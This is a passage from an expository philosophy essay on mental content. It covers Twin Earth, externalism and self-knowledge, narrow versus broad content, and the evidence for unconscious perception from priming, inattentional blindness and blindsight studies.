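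In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that other people's use of a word can also affect what someone thinks. In his example, a man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, such as that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

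Burge then supposes that the man had lived among people who also used "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Everything else about the man is the same up to the moment he speaks to his doctor, including his pains, his physical history, and the words he has heard and said. In Burge's view, he would have had no thoughts about arthritis, because nobody around him used the word for that disease specifically and he had no other way of acquiring the idea. When he said "I have arthritis in my thigh", he would have expressed a different belief, which could have been true.

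Someone who rejects broad content could say that the man has his own, wider concept in both situations, and that his belief about his thigh is the same and true in both. His response to the doctor counts against this, because he thought he had been wrong about his illness. If he had been using his own concept, he could have replied that he used the word differently. This evidence is not conclusive, since a patient who wants treatment may simply adopt his doctor's way of talking.

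Burge and Putnam also disagree about how to describe the result. Putnam said that meanings "just ain't in the head". Burge thinks this is misleading, according to a review of his collected papers, *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On his view, the content is in the head, but things outside the head partly determine which content it is.

### What the twins have in common

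If someone asks Oscar and his double what they are thinking about, both will say "water". Each can tell by introspection that he is thinking about water and not about bread. But both notice the same things in their own minds, so if their thoughts differ in content, introspection does not reveal the difference.

Psychological role also doesn't show whether the twins' thoughts are about H2O or XYZ, if we describe that role narrowly, by what goes on inside the twins and how their bodies move. Both infer from "there is water in the jug" that they can quench their thirst, both reach for the jug, and both would be surprised if the liquid caught fire. A psychologist who doesn't know which planet she is on would expect all this whether the thoughts were about H2O or XYZ, so observing it would not make either more likely.

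We can also describe psychological role broadly, by the things the twins interact with. Oscar then seeks out and drinks H2O, while his double seeks out and drinks XYZ. This description distinguishes the twins by the liquids they drink. A philosopher who thinks that all content is narrow can accept that the liquids differ and deny that the thoughts do, so the broad description is not theory-independent evidence of a difference in content.

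The twins' behaviour does show that what they mean by "water" depends partly on their environment. If Oscar learned some chemistry and then discovered that a visitor's flask contained XYZ, he would say that the liquid in it had never been water. His double would say the same about a flask of H2O. The psychologist could learn from either twin that he means whatever liquid is really in the lakes around him, but she would have to test a lake to find out which liquid that is.

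### Moving between the planets

Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he never finds out. At first, he still uses "water" to mean the H2O he grew up with. But he now drinks XYZ every day and talks about it with his neighbours, and it seems that eventually his word, and the thoughts he expresses with it, will be about XYZ. Burge described such a case in 1988. He accepted that Oscar would have no sign that his thoughts had changed and would notice "no difference in the way things 'feel'" (quoted in *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'*, 2004).

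Paul Boghossian (1989) used such cases to argue that broad content threatens people's knowledge of their own minds. The basic argument runs as follows:

1. If content is broad, Oscar's thoughts about "water" have one content before the move and another long after it.
2. Oscar cannot tell by introspection which of these contents his present thought has.
3. If he cannot tell this, he does not know by introspection what he is thinking.
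4. So if content is broad, Oscar does not know by introspection what he is thinking.

Burge rejects the third step. Oscar cannot judge "I am thinking that water is wet" without thinking that water is wet, just as nobody can write that sentence without writing "water is wet". The thought and his judgement about it both concern H2O while he is on Earth, and both concern XYZ long after the move. The judgement is true in either case, so Burge calls it self-verifying. He adds that Oscar does not first have to check the conditions that give his thought its content. Likewise, someone who sees a barn can know that it is there without first establishing that her eyes are working and the light is normal.

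"Thinking" here means only having the thought in mind, whether or not one believes it. Few reports of mental states are self-verifying in this way. Boghossian pointed out that judging "I am afraid that the water is poisoned" doesn't make Oscar afraid, and judging that he thought about water yesterday doesn't make it true. Judgements about standing beliefs, which people hold even when they aren't thinking about them, don't make themselves true either.

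Burge's idea can still explain more than these limits suggest. Nichols and Stich propose that introspection works by copying. If they are right, and Oscar's copy means the same as the original, he might mistake mild curiosity about the water for fear, but he would not be wrong about which liquid his state was about.

Many critics accept that Oscar's judgement is bound to be true but doubt that this is enough for him to know what he is thinking. Someone who wakes up in a dark van can think "I am here now" and be certain of being right without having any idea where she is. Similarly, Oscar's judgement would be true on either planet, so its truth does not help him tell one content from the other. Some critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* argue that a person in his position does not understand his own thought well enough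 to count as knowing it.

Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens reply that Oscar can know that he is thinking that water is wet without knowing whether this thought has the same content as one he had before the move. They call the second kind of knowledge comparative knowledge, and many of Burge's defenders agree that introspection may not provide it. They deny that Oscar's judgement is a lucky guess, because it changes whenever the thought does. If he had been thinking about XYZ instead of H2O, he would have judged that he was thinking about XYZ.

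Boghossian also has an argument from memory, which he directed against Burge's reply. Suppose that Oscar knew, while he was still on Earth, that he was thinking about water:

1. If he has forgotten nothing, he still knows on Twin Earth whatever he knew on Earth.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. On Twin Earth, he does not know what he was thinking then.
4. So he did not know it on Earth either.

Philosophers have challenged all three premises. People can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. For example, a driver may know that the building she passed was a barn, until she enters a district full of fake barn fronts and can no longer be sure. Burge rejects the third premise because he thinks memory preserves the old content, so Oscar still knows what he thought on Earth, even though he cannot compare it with what he thinks now.

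Peter Ludlow once defended a stranger view, that the contents of Oscar's memories change along with the rest of his thoughts. The move could then make a true memory false. If Oscar remembers that as a child he thought water was delicious, he now credits his younger self with a thought about XYZ that he never had. Ludlow replied that the change is useful. Oscar once learned that people can drown in water, and it helps him now to remember that they can drown in XYZ. A critic can answer that Oscar has then forgotten something about water, which would make the second premise false.

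The memory argument is therefore weaker than it first looks, but Sanford Goldberg has shown that the problem does not depend on memory. Suppose Oscar learns that someone has been moving him back and forth between the planets, but does not learn which one he is on now. He judges, truly, that he is thinking that water is wet. He also knows that his words could mean either of two things. He cannot tell which by examining his own mind, so it would be odd to insist that he knows what he is thinking.

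This shows that Oscar can lack such knowledge in unusual circumstances, but not that people generally do. A driver can know by sight that she is passing a barn if there are no fakes nearby, even if she couldn't tell a good fake from a real one. Similarly, people who never move between planets may not need to rule out having thoughts about XYZ. Ludlow replies that smaller moves are common. An American who settles in Britain may gradually come to mean a different leaf by "endive", and philosophers in different circles use "pragmatism" for different doctrines without noticing. According to *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, many philosophers admit that a real switch would undermine a person's knowledge of her thoughts, but many insist that such switches are rare.

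Boghossian presented the difficulty as a puzzle and did not think that people fail to know their own minds. *Content and Justification*, a review of his collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that he still thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained how people know their minds if content is broad.

Despite the puzzle, a theorist can still use Oscar's reports as evidence. When he says that he is thinking about water and not bread, she can accept this on either planet. But to know whether his thought concerns H2O, she has to find out where he has been living.

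### Knowledge of the world from an armchair

Boghossian worries that broad content leaves people knowing too little about their thoughts. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argued that people who could know broad contents by introspection would know too much about the world. By privileged access he meant being able to know what one is thinking just by reflecting, without investigating or assuming anything about one's surroundings. His argument is short:

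1. If people have privileged access, Oscar can know just by reflecting that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. If the content of this thought is broad, the fact that he is thinking it implies some fact about his surroundings, and he can know this implication just by reflecting.
3. So if people have privileged access and this content is broad, Oscar can deduce a fact about his surroundings without leaving his armchair.

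Nobody can discover a fact of this kind from an armchair, so McKinsey concluded that broad content and privileged access are incompatible.

Burge had argued that the two are compatible because a thought can depend on something without the thinker being able to work this out. For example, Oscar could not have existed without his mother, but he can know that he exists without knowing anything about her. McKinsey agreed, but replied that this kind of dependence doesn't make a thought's content broad. None of Oscar's mental states could have existed without his mother, so if it did, all of them would have broad content and calling a content broad would be trivial. In McKinsey's view, calling a content broad is a claim about what it means to say that someone is thinking, for example, that water is wet, and Oscar should be able to work out by reflection what follows from that meaning.

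McKinsey also criticised Donald Davidson, who had defended knowledge of one's own thoughts by pointing out that a thought can be inside the head even if we describe it by relating it to things outside. McKinsey replied that Oscar would then know only that something was happening in him, which for all he knew might be "an episode of indigestion". Oscar would have access to the vehicle of his thought but not to its content.

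The most direct reply is to deny that Oscar can know by reflection what his thought implies about his surroundings. The implied fact is hard to identify. It cannot be that water exists, because Burge allows that someone in a world without water could form the concept of water by theorising about hydrogen and oxygen. For thinkers like Oscar, who have no chemical theories, Jessica Brown and Boghossian suggest a weaker implication, that either water exists or has existed, or other people have the concept of water. It would still be remarkable if Oscar could learn this by reflection alone. But their critics point out that nobody has shown these are the only ways to acquire the concept.

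Boghossian tries to support the implication by imagining Dry Earth, where everything that looks like water is a hologram. If its inhabitants can think about water, Oscar cannot infer that water exists from his thinking about it. But Boghossian argues that defenders of broad content cannot give a good account of what these people are thinking. He suggests that a concept that applies to nothing would have to be a description, as the concept of a unicorn is roughly that of a horse with a horn. Most defenders of broad content think that the ordinary concept of water is not a description. So whether someone had a simple concept or a description would depend on whether there was any water around her, which seems absurd. Some of his opponents deny that this is absurd, and others have proposed accounts on which it does not follow.

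Martin Davies and Crispin Wright allow that Oscar could know both that he is thinking about water and that this implies there is water. They deny that he could first learn that there is water by inferring it from these two premises. An argument that includes its conclusion among its premises may be valid, but it gives nobody a new reason to believe the conclusion, and Davies and Wright think Oscar's reasoning has a similar fault. If he seriously doubted that there was any water, and knew that thoughts about water require it, he would also have to doubt that he was having such a thought. He must therefore take it for granted that there is water before he can be confident that he is thinking about it.

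This explains why the deduction seems like cheating, but if Oscar's confidence about what he is thinking rests on an assumption about the lakes, something must entitle him to that assumption. If it is experience, he does not know what he is thinking just by reflecting. Wright holds that people are ordinarily entitled to such assumptions unless they have reason for doubt. Critics reply that it is absurd to suppose that someone could be entitled to believe that water exists without any evidence, whether or not she reaches the belief by argument.

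Others accept that knowing one's own thoughts depends partly on experience of the world. Bill Brewer, for example, argues that nobody could have the concept of water without being able to pick some out by perception. If so, Oscar already knows that there is water when he begins to reflect, so his conclusion is unsurprising.

A distinction of Alex Byrne's, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this option easier to accept. McKinsey's argument threatens the idea that people can know their thoughts in a way that requires no knowledge of the world, but it does not show that other people could know Oscar's thoughts as well as he does. Oscar can say at once whether he is thinking about water or bread, while a friend sitting beside him who knows just as much about the lakes can only guess. This advantage is enough to make introspection useful as evidence of content.

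### One kind of content or two?

Philosophers who think that content is broad can accept that introspection misses part of it. This suits tracking theorists, who would expect people to need to investigate the world to find out what their states track. Pierre Jacob finds it more plausible that content is broad than that introspection has any special authority, and he thinks that using claims about introspection to refute broad content puts "the cart before the horse".

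But this response leaves out what the twins share. Both reach for the jug because they are thirsty and think it holds something to drink, and it is natural to explain this by a content their thoughts share. Brian Loar, Terence Horgan and John Tienson therefore distinguish narrow content from broad content. On their view, consciousness gives both twins the same narrow content, but their broad contents differ because these also depend on the twins' surroundings. The narrow content might be something like "the clear, drinkable liquid around here is wet", which picks out H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. They can then say that introspection reveals narrow content well enough, and that people need to know about their surroundings only to learn the broad content.

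Loar, Horgan, Tienson and George Graham support narrow content with the case of a brain in a vat. An exact copy of a woman's brain sits in a tank of nourishing liquid, and a computer stimulates it just as the world stimulates hers. When she believes that she is lying on a beach sipping a frappé, it seems that the brain in the vat believes this about itself too, although its belief is false. The brain has no beach or frappé to interact with, so its surroundings cannot give it these contents. Loar argues that its experiences purport to refer to things, even if there is nothing for them to refer to.

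Horgan and Tienson argue more generally that two people whose experiences match throughout their lives must share many of their beliefs. They would perceive things the same way, and the same perceptions would strike them as true, so they would share many beliefs about what they perceive. They would also have the same experiences of wondering, doubting and accepting, so they would share many other beliefs. The argument relies on the disputed claim that thoughts have an experiential character of their own.

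According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Wilson objects that the verdict about brains in vats already reflects a theory and that many opponents will reject that verdict. The case of Oscar and his double supports his objection. If thoughts that seem exactly alike to introspection can differ in content, the fact that life in the vat would seem just like life on the beach cannot show that the contents are the same. A tracking theorist could say that a brain that has always been in a vat has never had thoughts about beaches. The vat example is more persuasive for experiences of simple shapes and colours. It is very hard to believe that the brain could have an experience just like seeing a red ball without it seeming to the brain that something red and round was there.

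Katalin Farkas agrees that consciousness is the best explanation of narrow content, but thinks Loar and the others should not have also accepted broad content. David Pitt also rejects broad content, and argues against the intuitions that support it. Suppose Alice and Twin Alice each have a brother called Bob, and Alice's brother is happy while Twin Alice's is miserable. When both think "Bob is happy", only Alice's thought is true. On a simple version of the narrow view, the two thoughts have the same content, roughly that the person called Bob around here is happy. They differ in truth value because a different person fits that description in each place.

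Supporters of this view can therefore explain why the twins' thoughts differ in truth without saying that the thoughts differ in content. To do so, they have to reject a principle that the original Twin Earth argument needed, that thoughts with the same content must be about the same thing. Introspection and narrow psychological role provide no evidence for this principle, because they do not reveal what a thought is about. Supporters disagree with Loar partly over whether to count what a thought refers to as part of its content.

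### Ascribing contents to oneself

Mendelovici agrees with Farkas and Pitt that all genuine content is narrow, but she also tries to explain why it seems right to say that Oscar's thought is about H2O. She starts from the fact that people often mean more than they have in mind at the time. Mendelovici and Bourget give the example of a philosopher who remarks that the mental "supervenes" on the physical. If a colleague asks what she means, she may say that any two possible worlds that are physically alike are also mentally alike. She was not thinking about possible worlds when she made the remark, and probably had only a rough sense of the idea. Mendelovici and Bourget call what she had in mind the immediate content of her thought, and what she spells out afterwards its reflective content.

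On Mendelovici's account, a thought has its reflective content because the thinker is disposed to ascribe that content to herself, even if she never does. Not every ascription counts, since she may be tired or careless. The content depends on what she would say if she were alert and had plenty of time to think.

The account applies to Oscar even though he has never heard of H2O. If he reflected on his thought that water is wet, he would take himself to mean that the clear liquid in the lakes around here is wet. That liquid is H2O, so he would be ascribing to himself a thought about H2O. Similarly, if Nadia says that whoever lives next door is kind, and Ann lives next door, Nadia has said something about Ann even if they have never met. Burge's patient would probably say on reflection that he means the disease that doctors call arthritis, so what his thought is about depends on how doctors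 use the word.

The account works only if people would give suitable descriptions. If by "water" Oscar simply means "the liquid around here," his thoughts should be about XYZ as soon as he wakes up on Twin Earth, but most philosophers think the change would be gradual. He would have to mean something more like "the liquid I have mostly been drinking and talking about," and it is not obvious that he would say so. Saul Kripke and others have objected more generally to treating thoughts about kinds and individuals as disguised descriptions. Mendelovici and Bourget think later philosophers have answered these objections.

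Mendelovici denies that reflective content is strictly content when it goes beyond immediate content. As *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* explains, she accepts that people mean these richer contents, but not that their thoughts intentionally represent them. She and Bourget defined intentionality by pointing to a feature that people notice in themselves through introspection, and introspection does not reveal reflective content. They also argue that being disposed to ascribe a content is very different from having it in mind.

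If Mendelovici and Bourget are right, what introspection misses in Oscar's case is not genuine content. They acknowledge, however, that whether such contents count as intentional depends largely on how we define "intentional". They also describe a version of the account on which reflective contents are genuine but derived. Both versions explain in the same way how Oscar's thought comes to concern H2O.

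Pautz objects to that explanation with the example of a child without language. Lina, a character from Mendelovici's book, has lived alone on an island all her life. Pautz supposes that even before she has any words, she has beliefs and desires about particular objects and kinds of thing on the island, and that there are fairly definite facts about what would make her beliefs true. But she need not be disposed to reflect on her thoughts and spell out what they mean. Pautz thinks her experiences and her many dispositions to act are enough to give her these beliefs. Mendelovici has suggested that children and animals may be able to ascribe contents to themselves because doing so is undemanding, but Pautz wonders whether there is any evidence that they do.

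Lina's behaviour probably would not show whether she can think about her own thoughts. Suppose she buries a shell, comes back the next day and digs in the right place, ignoring other shells that look just like it. This is good evidence that she remembers that particular shell, but we would expect her to do the same even if she could not think about her own thoughts.

Loar does not face this difficulty, because he holds that Lina's causal connections to the shell can help make her belief a belief about that shell, whatever she would say about it. Pautz's own theory also uses causal connections to explain broad content. Mendelovici could reply that Lina has only narrow contents and that her brain merely tracks the shell. But then Lina's beliefs will come to concern particular things in a new way once she grows up and learns to reflect on what she means, even if she still digs up shells exactly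 as before.

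## Contents the subject is not aware of

Nadia has to pick her daughter up from school at three. She believes this all day, though she thinks of it only once or twice, and this standing belief explains why she turns down a meeting at half past two. Later she drives to the school on autopilot. She stops at red lights and makes room for cyclists, but when she arrives she has no idea how many lights were red. Her mind presumably represented the lights as she reached them, although she seems not to have been aware of it. She may instead have been aware of them and forgotten at once. During the drive, her visual system also computed the shapes and distances of things on the road, by steps she could not have noticed however closely she paid attention.

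The belief about three o'clock and the state that made Nadia brake both seem to be hers. The steps in her visual system seem to belong only to a part of her, and philosophers call such states subpersonal. According to Phillips, in *Consciousness and criterion*, Tyler Burge counts a representation as the individual's own perception when it has the right connection to what she does as a whole individual, especially to the guidance of her actions.

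### Standing beliefs and early vision

If someone asks Nadia when school finishes, she will think "three o'clock", and she can report this thought by introspection. Her report shows what she is thinking now. It is also good evidence of what she believed an hour ago, but only because such a ready answer usually comes from a belief the person already had. If asked whether Paris has more bridges than Prague, she might form an opinion on the spot.

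People's behaviour is sometimes better evidence of their standing beliefs than what they think when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who says he is not sexist, and whose conscious thoughts about it are fair, but who behaves in plainly sexist ways. We would naturally say that he has sexist beliefs he doesn't know about. He could be wrong about what he believes even if he is right about all his conscious thoughts. However, his behaviour doesn't settle exactly what those beliefs are. If he keeps interrupting women, he might believe that their opinions matter less, or that they will not object.

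Introspection reveals even less about the visual system. A flat disc with shading looks like a bump if it is lighter at the top and like a dent if it is lighter at the bottom. Psychologists explain this by attributing to the visual system an assumption that light comes from above. Nadia can report the bump, but she could not discover the assumption by introspection. She doesn't reason with it either. If a friend tells her that the lamp is on the floor, the disc may still look like a bump. The evidence for the assumption is a pattern of errors in how things look to her. Someone's mistake about lifting a dictionary on the moon is similarly evidence of how its weight seems to them, but that mistake is an error of inference.

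### An unseen digit

Psychologists can produce a state similar to the one that made Nadia brake in the laboratory. In 1998, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues showed people a number on a screen, the target, and asked them to press one of two buttons to say whether it was more or less than 5. Just before each target, they very briefly flashed another number, the prime, and used meaningless patterns called masks to help hide it.

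As Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) explain, people answered faster when the target and an unseen prime were on the same side of 5. For example, they would be quicker to judge that 7 is more than 5 after an unseen 9 than after an unseen 4. They were also faster when the prime and the target were the same number. Measurements of brain activity suggested that an unseen prime could even start to prepare the hand that would have given the correct answer for the prime.

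The researchers tested whether people could see the primes instead of relying only on their reports. In tests that Dehaene (2002) reviews, people had to choose between two answers about a prime shown for 29 milliseconds. They were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing, and the number experiments gave similar results. A short test could miss a slight ability to see the primes, but anything people did see helped them very little.

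It is harder to say what the unseen 9 leads someone to represent. Her state might have the content *nine*, or only *more than five*, or it might have no content and simply start a movement, because she has pressed the same button for a visible 9 many times. To test the last possibility, Naccache and Dehaene (2001) included primes that never appeared as targets, so nobody had practised responding to them. These primes still affected people's answers, which is evidence against mere habit but fits *nine* and *more than five* equally well. The benefit of repeating a number suggests a content more specific than *more than five*, although a repeated digit also repeats a shape. Naccache and colleagues conclude that the brain processes unseen numbers as quantities.

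An unseen prime produces a state with a small psychological role. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996), in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, found that an unseen word affected people's judgements about the meaning of a second word only if the second word followed within about a tenth of a second. Pairs with a visible prime also influenced how people responded to the next pair, but pairs with an unseen prime did not. Someone who sees a 9 can add one to it, remember it or tell a friend about it, and all of this is evidence that she represents nine. When the 9 is unseen, the only evidence is that she presses a button slightly faster or slower. It is also unclear whether the state is hers by Burge's standard, since the prime affects how quickly she acts but gives her no basis for a choice.

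### When "no" means "not sure"

In most research on awareness, psychologists ask people what they noticed. In studies of inattentional blindness, people concentrate on a demanding task while something unexpected appears in plain view. In the best-known study, people counted the passes in a basketball game while a woman in a gorilla suit walked through it, and about half did not report her. Many researchers concluded that people who miss such things do not see them at all.

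*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with more than 25,000 people, that tested this conclusion. In the first, 374 people saw a cross for a fifth of a second on each trial and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the edge of the display. The experimenters asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and 107 people said no. The experimenters then told these people about the line and asked them to say, or guess, whether it had been on the left or the right. If none of them had any information about the line, about half should have been correct, but 63.6% were.

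In the second experiment, 58.5% of the people who had noticed nothing correctly said whether the line was red or blue. In two other experiments, a shape moved across the screen for five seconds while people counted how often some squares bounced off the edges. As a group, those who denied noticing the shape did better than chance when asked about its colour and shape, but not when asked which side it had been on.

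People might say "no" even if they had seen something. Someone with a faint impression of a red line might be unsure of it, not think it unusual, or worry that "yes" would suggest she had been neglecting the cross. To answer, she has to decide how strong an impression deserves a "yes", and this standard is called her criterion. If it is high, she will deny seeing things she was dimly aware of. Phillips and Block discuss this as the "problem of the criterion", and it affects any study that treats a "no" as proof that someone was not aware of something.

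Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell whether something is there from how willing they are to say so. To apply it, an experimenter also has to ask the question when nothing unusual has appeared. In the fifth experiment, 71% of those who had been shown a shape said "yes", and so did about 7.3% of those who had not. The first figure is the hit rate and the second is the false alarm rate. Two formulas then give people's sensitivity, *d′*, and their bias, *c*:

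*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. Here z(0.71) is about 0.55 and z(0.073) is about −1.45, which makes *d′* about 2.0 and *c* about 0.45. A positive *c* means people lean towards "no". These people missed 29% of the shapes and reported a shape only 7% of the time when there was none. Equally sensitive people without this bias would have made each error about 16% of the time.

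A reviewer whose comments appeared with the paper thought its results were more modest than they sounded. In the first experiment, 68 of the 107 people chose the correct side and 39 the wrong one. If those 39 were guessing, about 39 of the others were probably lucky guessers, which leaves 29 who had some information about the line. Counting these 29 as having noticed it would lower the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%, and most of the 107 would still have been blind to the line. Nartker and colleagues reply that the reviewer is assuming people either see a thing or don't, whereas they think awareness comes in degrees. Because each person answered only once, we cannot tell from the figures alone whether many people had a little information or a few had a lot.

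In the third experiment, 204 people were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, yet as a group they still did better than chance. But the reviewer pointed out that 18 of them were also highly confident about which side the line was on, and 14 of those were right. These 18 may have misread the questions, and without them the group's advantage would probably disappear.

Another reviewer asked whether the correct answers might come from unconscious processing, as in priming. Nartker and colleagues accept that this is possible, but tentatively suggest that a deliberate answer about what something looked like is normally a sign of awareness. Either way, the group's answers depended on where the line had been, so at least some people had registered its position. Someone who says she noticed nothing may still have represented something, so her denial is weaker evidence about content than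 a report that she saw a red line on the left.

### Blindsight

The same dispute is sharper for people with blindsight, who have lost some or all of the primary visual cortex, the main area at the back of the brain that receives signals from the eyes. The most studied patient, GY, lost most of this area on the left side in a traffic accident when he was eight. He says that he has no vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp posts. Yet when experimenters make him guess which way something on that side is moving, he is right almost every time in some conditions. Another patient, DB, could tell an X from an O in a region where he said he saw nothing.

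Most researchers conclude that patients with blindsight can use visual information without being aware of it. Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that these patients have very poor but conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. In some experiments, the patient GY has to say in which of two periods a spot flashed. He can choose the period that gave him the stronger impression, even if neither impression was strong enough for him to say that he saw a spot. He can therefore choose very accurately even if he answers "no" when asked about each period separately.

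If Phillips is right, patients should report more awareness when the question encourages them to use a lower criterion. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked GY to press a button whenever he saw a bright light, and he hardly ever pressed it for lights in his blind area. When they asked him to press it whenever he was aware of something, he responded to the same lights across much of that area. In another experiment, GY knew where a black circle would flash. He detected it on 98% of trials at one location and 97% at another, reported being aware of it on 65% and 62%, and said he was "seeing a lot".

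Phillips can also explain a result that seems to show that GY's vision is unconscious. Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey asked GY to say where a striped pattern was not. In his good field of vision, he did better as the pattern became clearer. In his blind field, he did worse, and with a clear pattern he wrongly chose its actual location 62% of the time. When they asked him where the pattern was, he chose that location 64% of the time, so the instruction made almost no difference. Persaud and Cowey reasoned that he would have used the information correctly if he had been conscious of it. Phillips suggests that GY chose the place where he had the stronger impression and switched to the other only if he counted the pattern as seen, which he rarely did in his blind field.

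In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau reply that a cautious criterion does not fully explain blindsight. In one study, experimenters weakened the images in GY's good field so that he could tell images apart equally well in both fields. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials in his good field and only 3% in his blind one. He was just as willing to bet on his answers in the blind field, so he does not seem to have been more cautious there in general. But his bets there were less closely related to whether his answers were right.

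Phillips answers that equal success does not require equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell which traffic light is on from its position, while another driver might go by its colour alone. Similarly, GY might do equally well on both sides using impressions so different that he calls only one of them seeing. This is possible, but Michel and Lau point out that GY had lived with his condition for years and taken part in many experiments. If he had usable experiences all along, it is surprising that he never learned to tell when they were leading him to the right answer.

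They also doubt that GY's reported awareness is of the right kind. He may be aware that something is there, perhaps because he has learned to notice his own eye movements, without being aware of which way it is moving. That would explain why he answers differently when asked whether he is "aware" of something, but not how he knows the direction.

Researchers also disagree about what a criterion is. Cells in your brain that respond to elephants may fire now and then as you read this, but you don't have faint experiences of elephants. Michel and Lau infer that, besides the standard people use when they answer, there may be a perceptual criterion, a level that activity has to reach before there is any experience. Raising either would make people say "no" more often, and we cannot tell which has changed from signal detection theory alone. Phillips replies that a change of wording is more likely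 to alter how patients answer than what they experience. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, Phillips (2021) also argues that we should assume all perception is conscious until the evidence forces us to add an unconscious kind. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* points out that more careful measurements will not end the dispute unless the two sides also agree on how sensitivity and bias are related to consciousness.

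GY's choices are evidence of content whether Phillips is right or Michel and Lau are. When he says "up" for things that move up and "down" for things that move down, some state in him distinguishes the two directions and guides a deliberate answer. By Burge's standard, that state is therefore more plausibly GY's own than the state that an unseen digit produces. If Phillips is right that GY experiences the movement, introspection could in principle reveal the content too, but if Michel and Lau are right, only his choices can.

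### Searle's argument from aspects

So far the evidence suggests that people have states that respond to a line, a movement or a number, and that affect what they do. But do these states have content in the same sense as a conscious thought? John Searle thinks that they can have it only through a link with consciousness. Representing someone as Superman rather than as Clark Kent is what he calls representing him under a particular aspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of the argument:

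1. Every state with content represents its object under an aspect.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, represent things under an aspect.
3. So every state with content is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. While Lois Lane is asleep, her belief that Superman can fly consists only of some arrangement of neurons. Searle holds that no fact about those neurons, or about what they cause her to do, makes it a belief about Superman rather than Clark Kent. He thinks it counts as a belief about Superman because it can give rise to the conscious thought that Superman can fly. On this view, Nadia's belief about three o'clock has content all day, but the steps in her visual system have none because they could never become conscious.

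One objection is that we can often discover an aspect from behaviour. If Lois's cat is stuck on a roof, she will look for Superman and not bother Clark, even if she never stops to think about either of them. Searle can accept that her behaviour is evidence of the aspect but deny that it gives her belief that aspect. He could add that behaviour always fits more than one interpretation, as it does with rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. But then his argument depends on the disputed claim that consciousness can settle what behaviour leaves open.

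Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle builds consciousness into the idea of an aspect. If "aspect" means only that the same thing can be represented in different ways, consciousness does not seem necessary. For example, a shop's computer might list one customer under two names, offer her a discount under the first and send her a reminder under the second. Searle would say that the computer doesn't represent her at all, but he cannot assume this in an argument meant to show it.

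Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore complain that Searle never finds a suitable sense in which a state must be able to become conscious. Whether the state produced by the unseen 9 has content depends on which sense is chosen. That state fades within a fraction of a second, usually without leading to any conscious thought of nine. It has no content if it must be able to produce such a thought as things stand, but perhaps it does if it is enough that the same digit would have been visible had it stayed on the screen longer. On a sufficiently generous standard, even states of the visual system might qualify, since we can imagine surgery that would make them conscious. Searle's conclusion would then no longer conflict with cognitive science.

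David Pitt, by contrast, objects that Searle is committed to the view that a state must be conscious to have content at all. If so, being able to cause a conscious state doesn't give a state content, any more than being able to cause a fire makes a match hot. Pitt concludes that standing beliefs have no content.

### Does a belief lose its content when nobody is thinking about it?

Angela Mendelovici also holds that only conscious states have content, strictly speaking. According to *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, she therefore has to account for each kind of state that seems to have content without being conscious. She denies that standing beliefs have genuine content. On her view, Nadia's belief that she has to be at the school at three has content only in a derived sense, because Nadia is disposed to accept that she represents this. Nobody is disposed to ascribe to herself the rules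 of grammar or the calculations of early vision, so these lack even derived content and merely track things or carry information about them.

By contrast, she thinks the absent-minded driver and people with blindsight probably do have conscious states, which therefore have content, but are not aware of them. This sounds like Phillips's view, but it is harder to test. Phillips expects GY to report his experiences if someone asks the right question. An experience that its subject is not aware of might not show up in any report, whatever criterion the subject uses for reporting. The evidence for it would have to come from the subject's behaviour, and someone who thinks the states are unconscious would expect the same behaviour.

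Stratman questions Mendelovici's treatment of standing beliefs with the example of a parent who has to collect her child at three. On Mendelovici's view, the parent's belief has genuine content when it crosses her mind, loses it when she turns to something else, and gets it back when she next looks at the clock. Stratman thinks it mysterious that content could go on and off "like a light switch". It would be simpler to say that such beliefs always have genuine content or that they never do. The first option would make Mendelovici's theory wrong, and the second would mean that most of what people believe and want has no genuine content, which is hard to accept.

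Mendelovici could deny that anything is being switched on and off. On her account, Nadia's belief is a disposition, and a conscious thought about the school is a separate event that comes and goes. Similarly, a glass is fragile all day but breaks only when it falls. Galen Strawson holds a similar view, that having a belief is being disposed to be in a state with content, rather than being in one. This answers the complaint about the light switch, but only by accepting that the belief itself never has genuine content, which is one of the two options Stratman offers her.

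Mendelovici would then have to explain why Nadia turns down the meeting even though she isn't thinking about her daughter. She can say that the disposition explains this, and that its derived content is enough for ordinary talk about beliefs. Stratman asks why derived content should not count as a kind of content, and suspects that the dispute is about how to use the word "content". Others who base content on consciousness do count it. Uriah Kriegel, for example, thinks that an unconscious state has whatever content a perfectly rational and well-informed interpreter would ascribe to it.

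### The case from cognitive science

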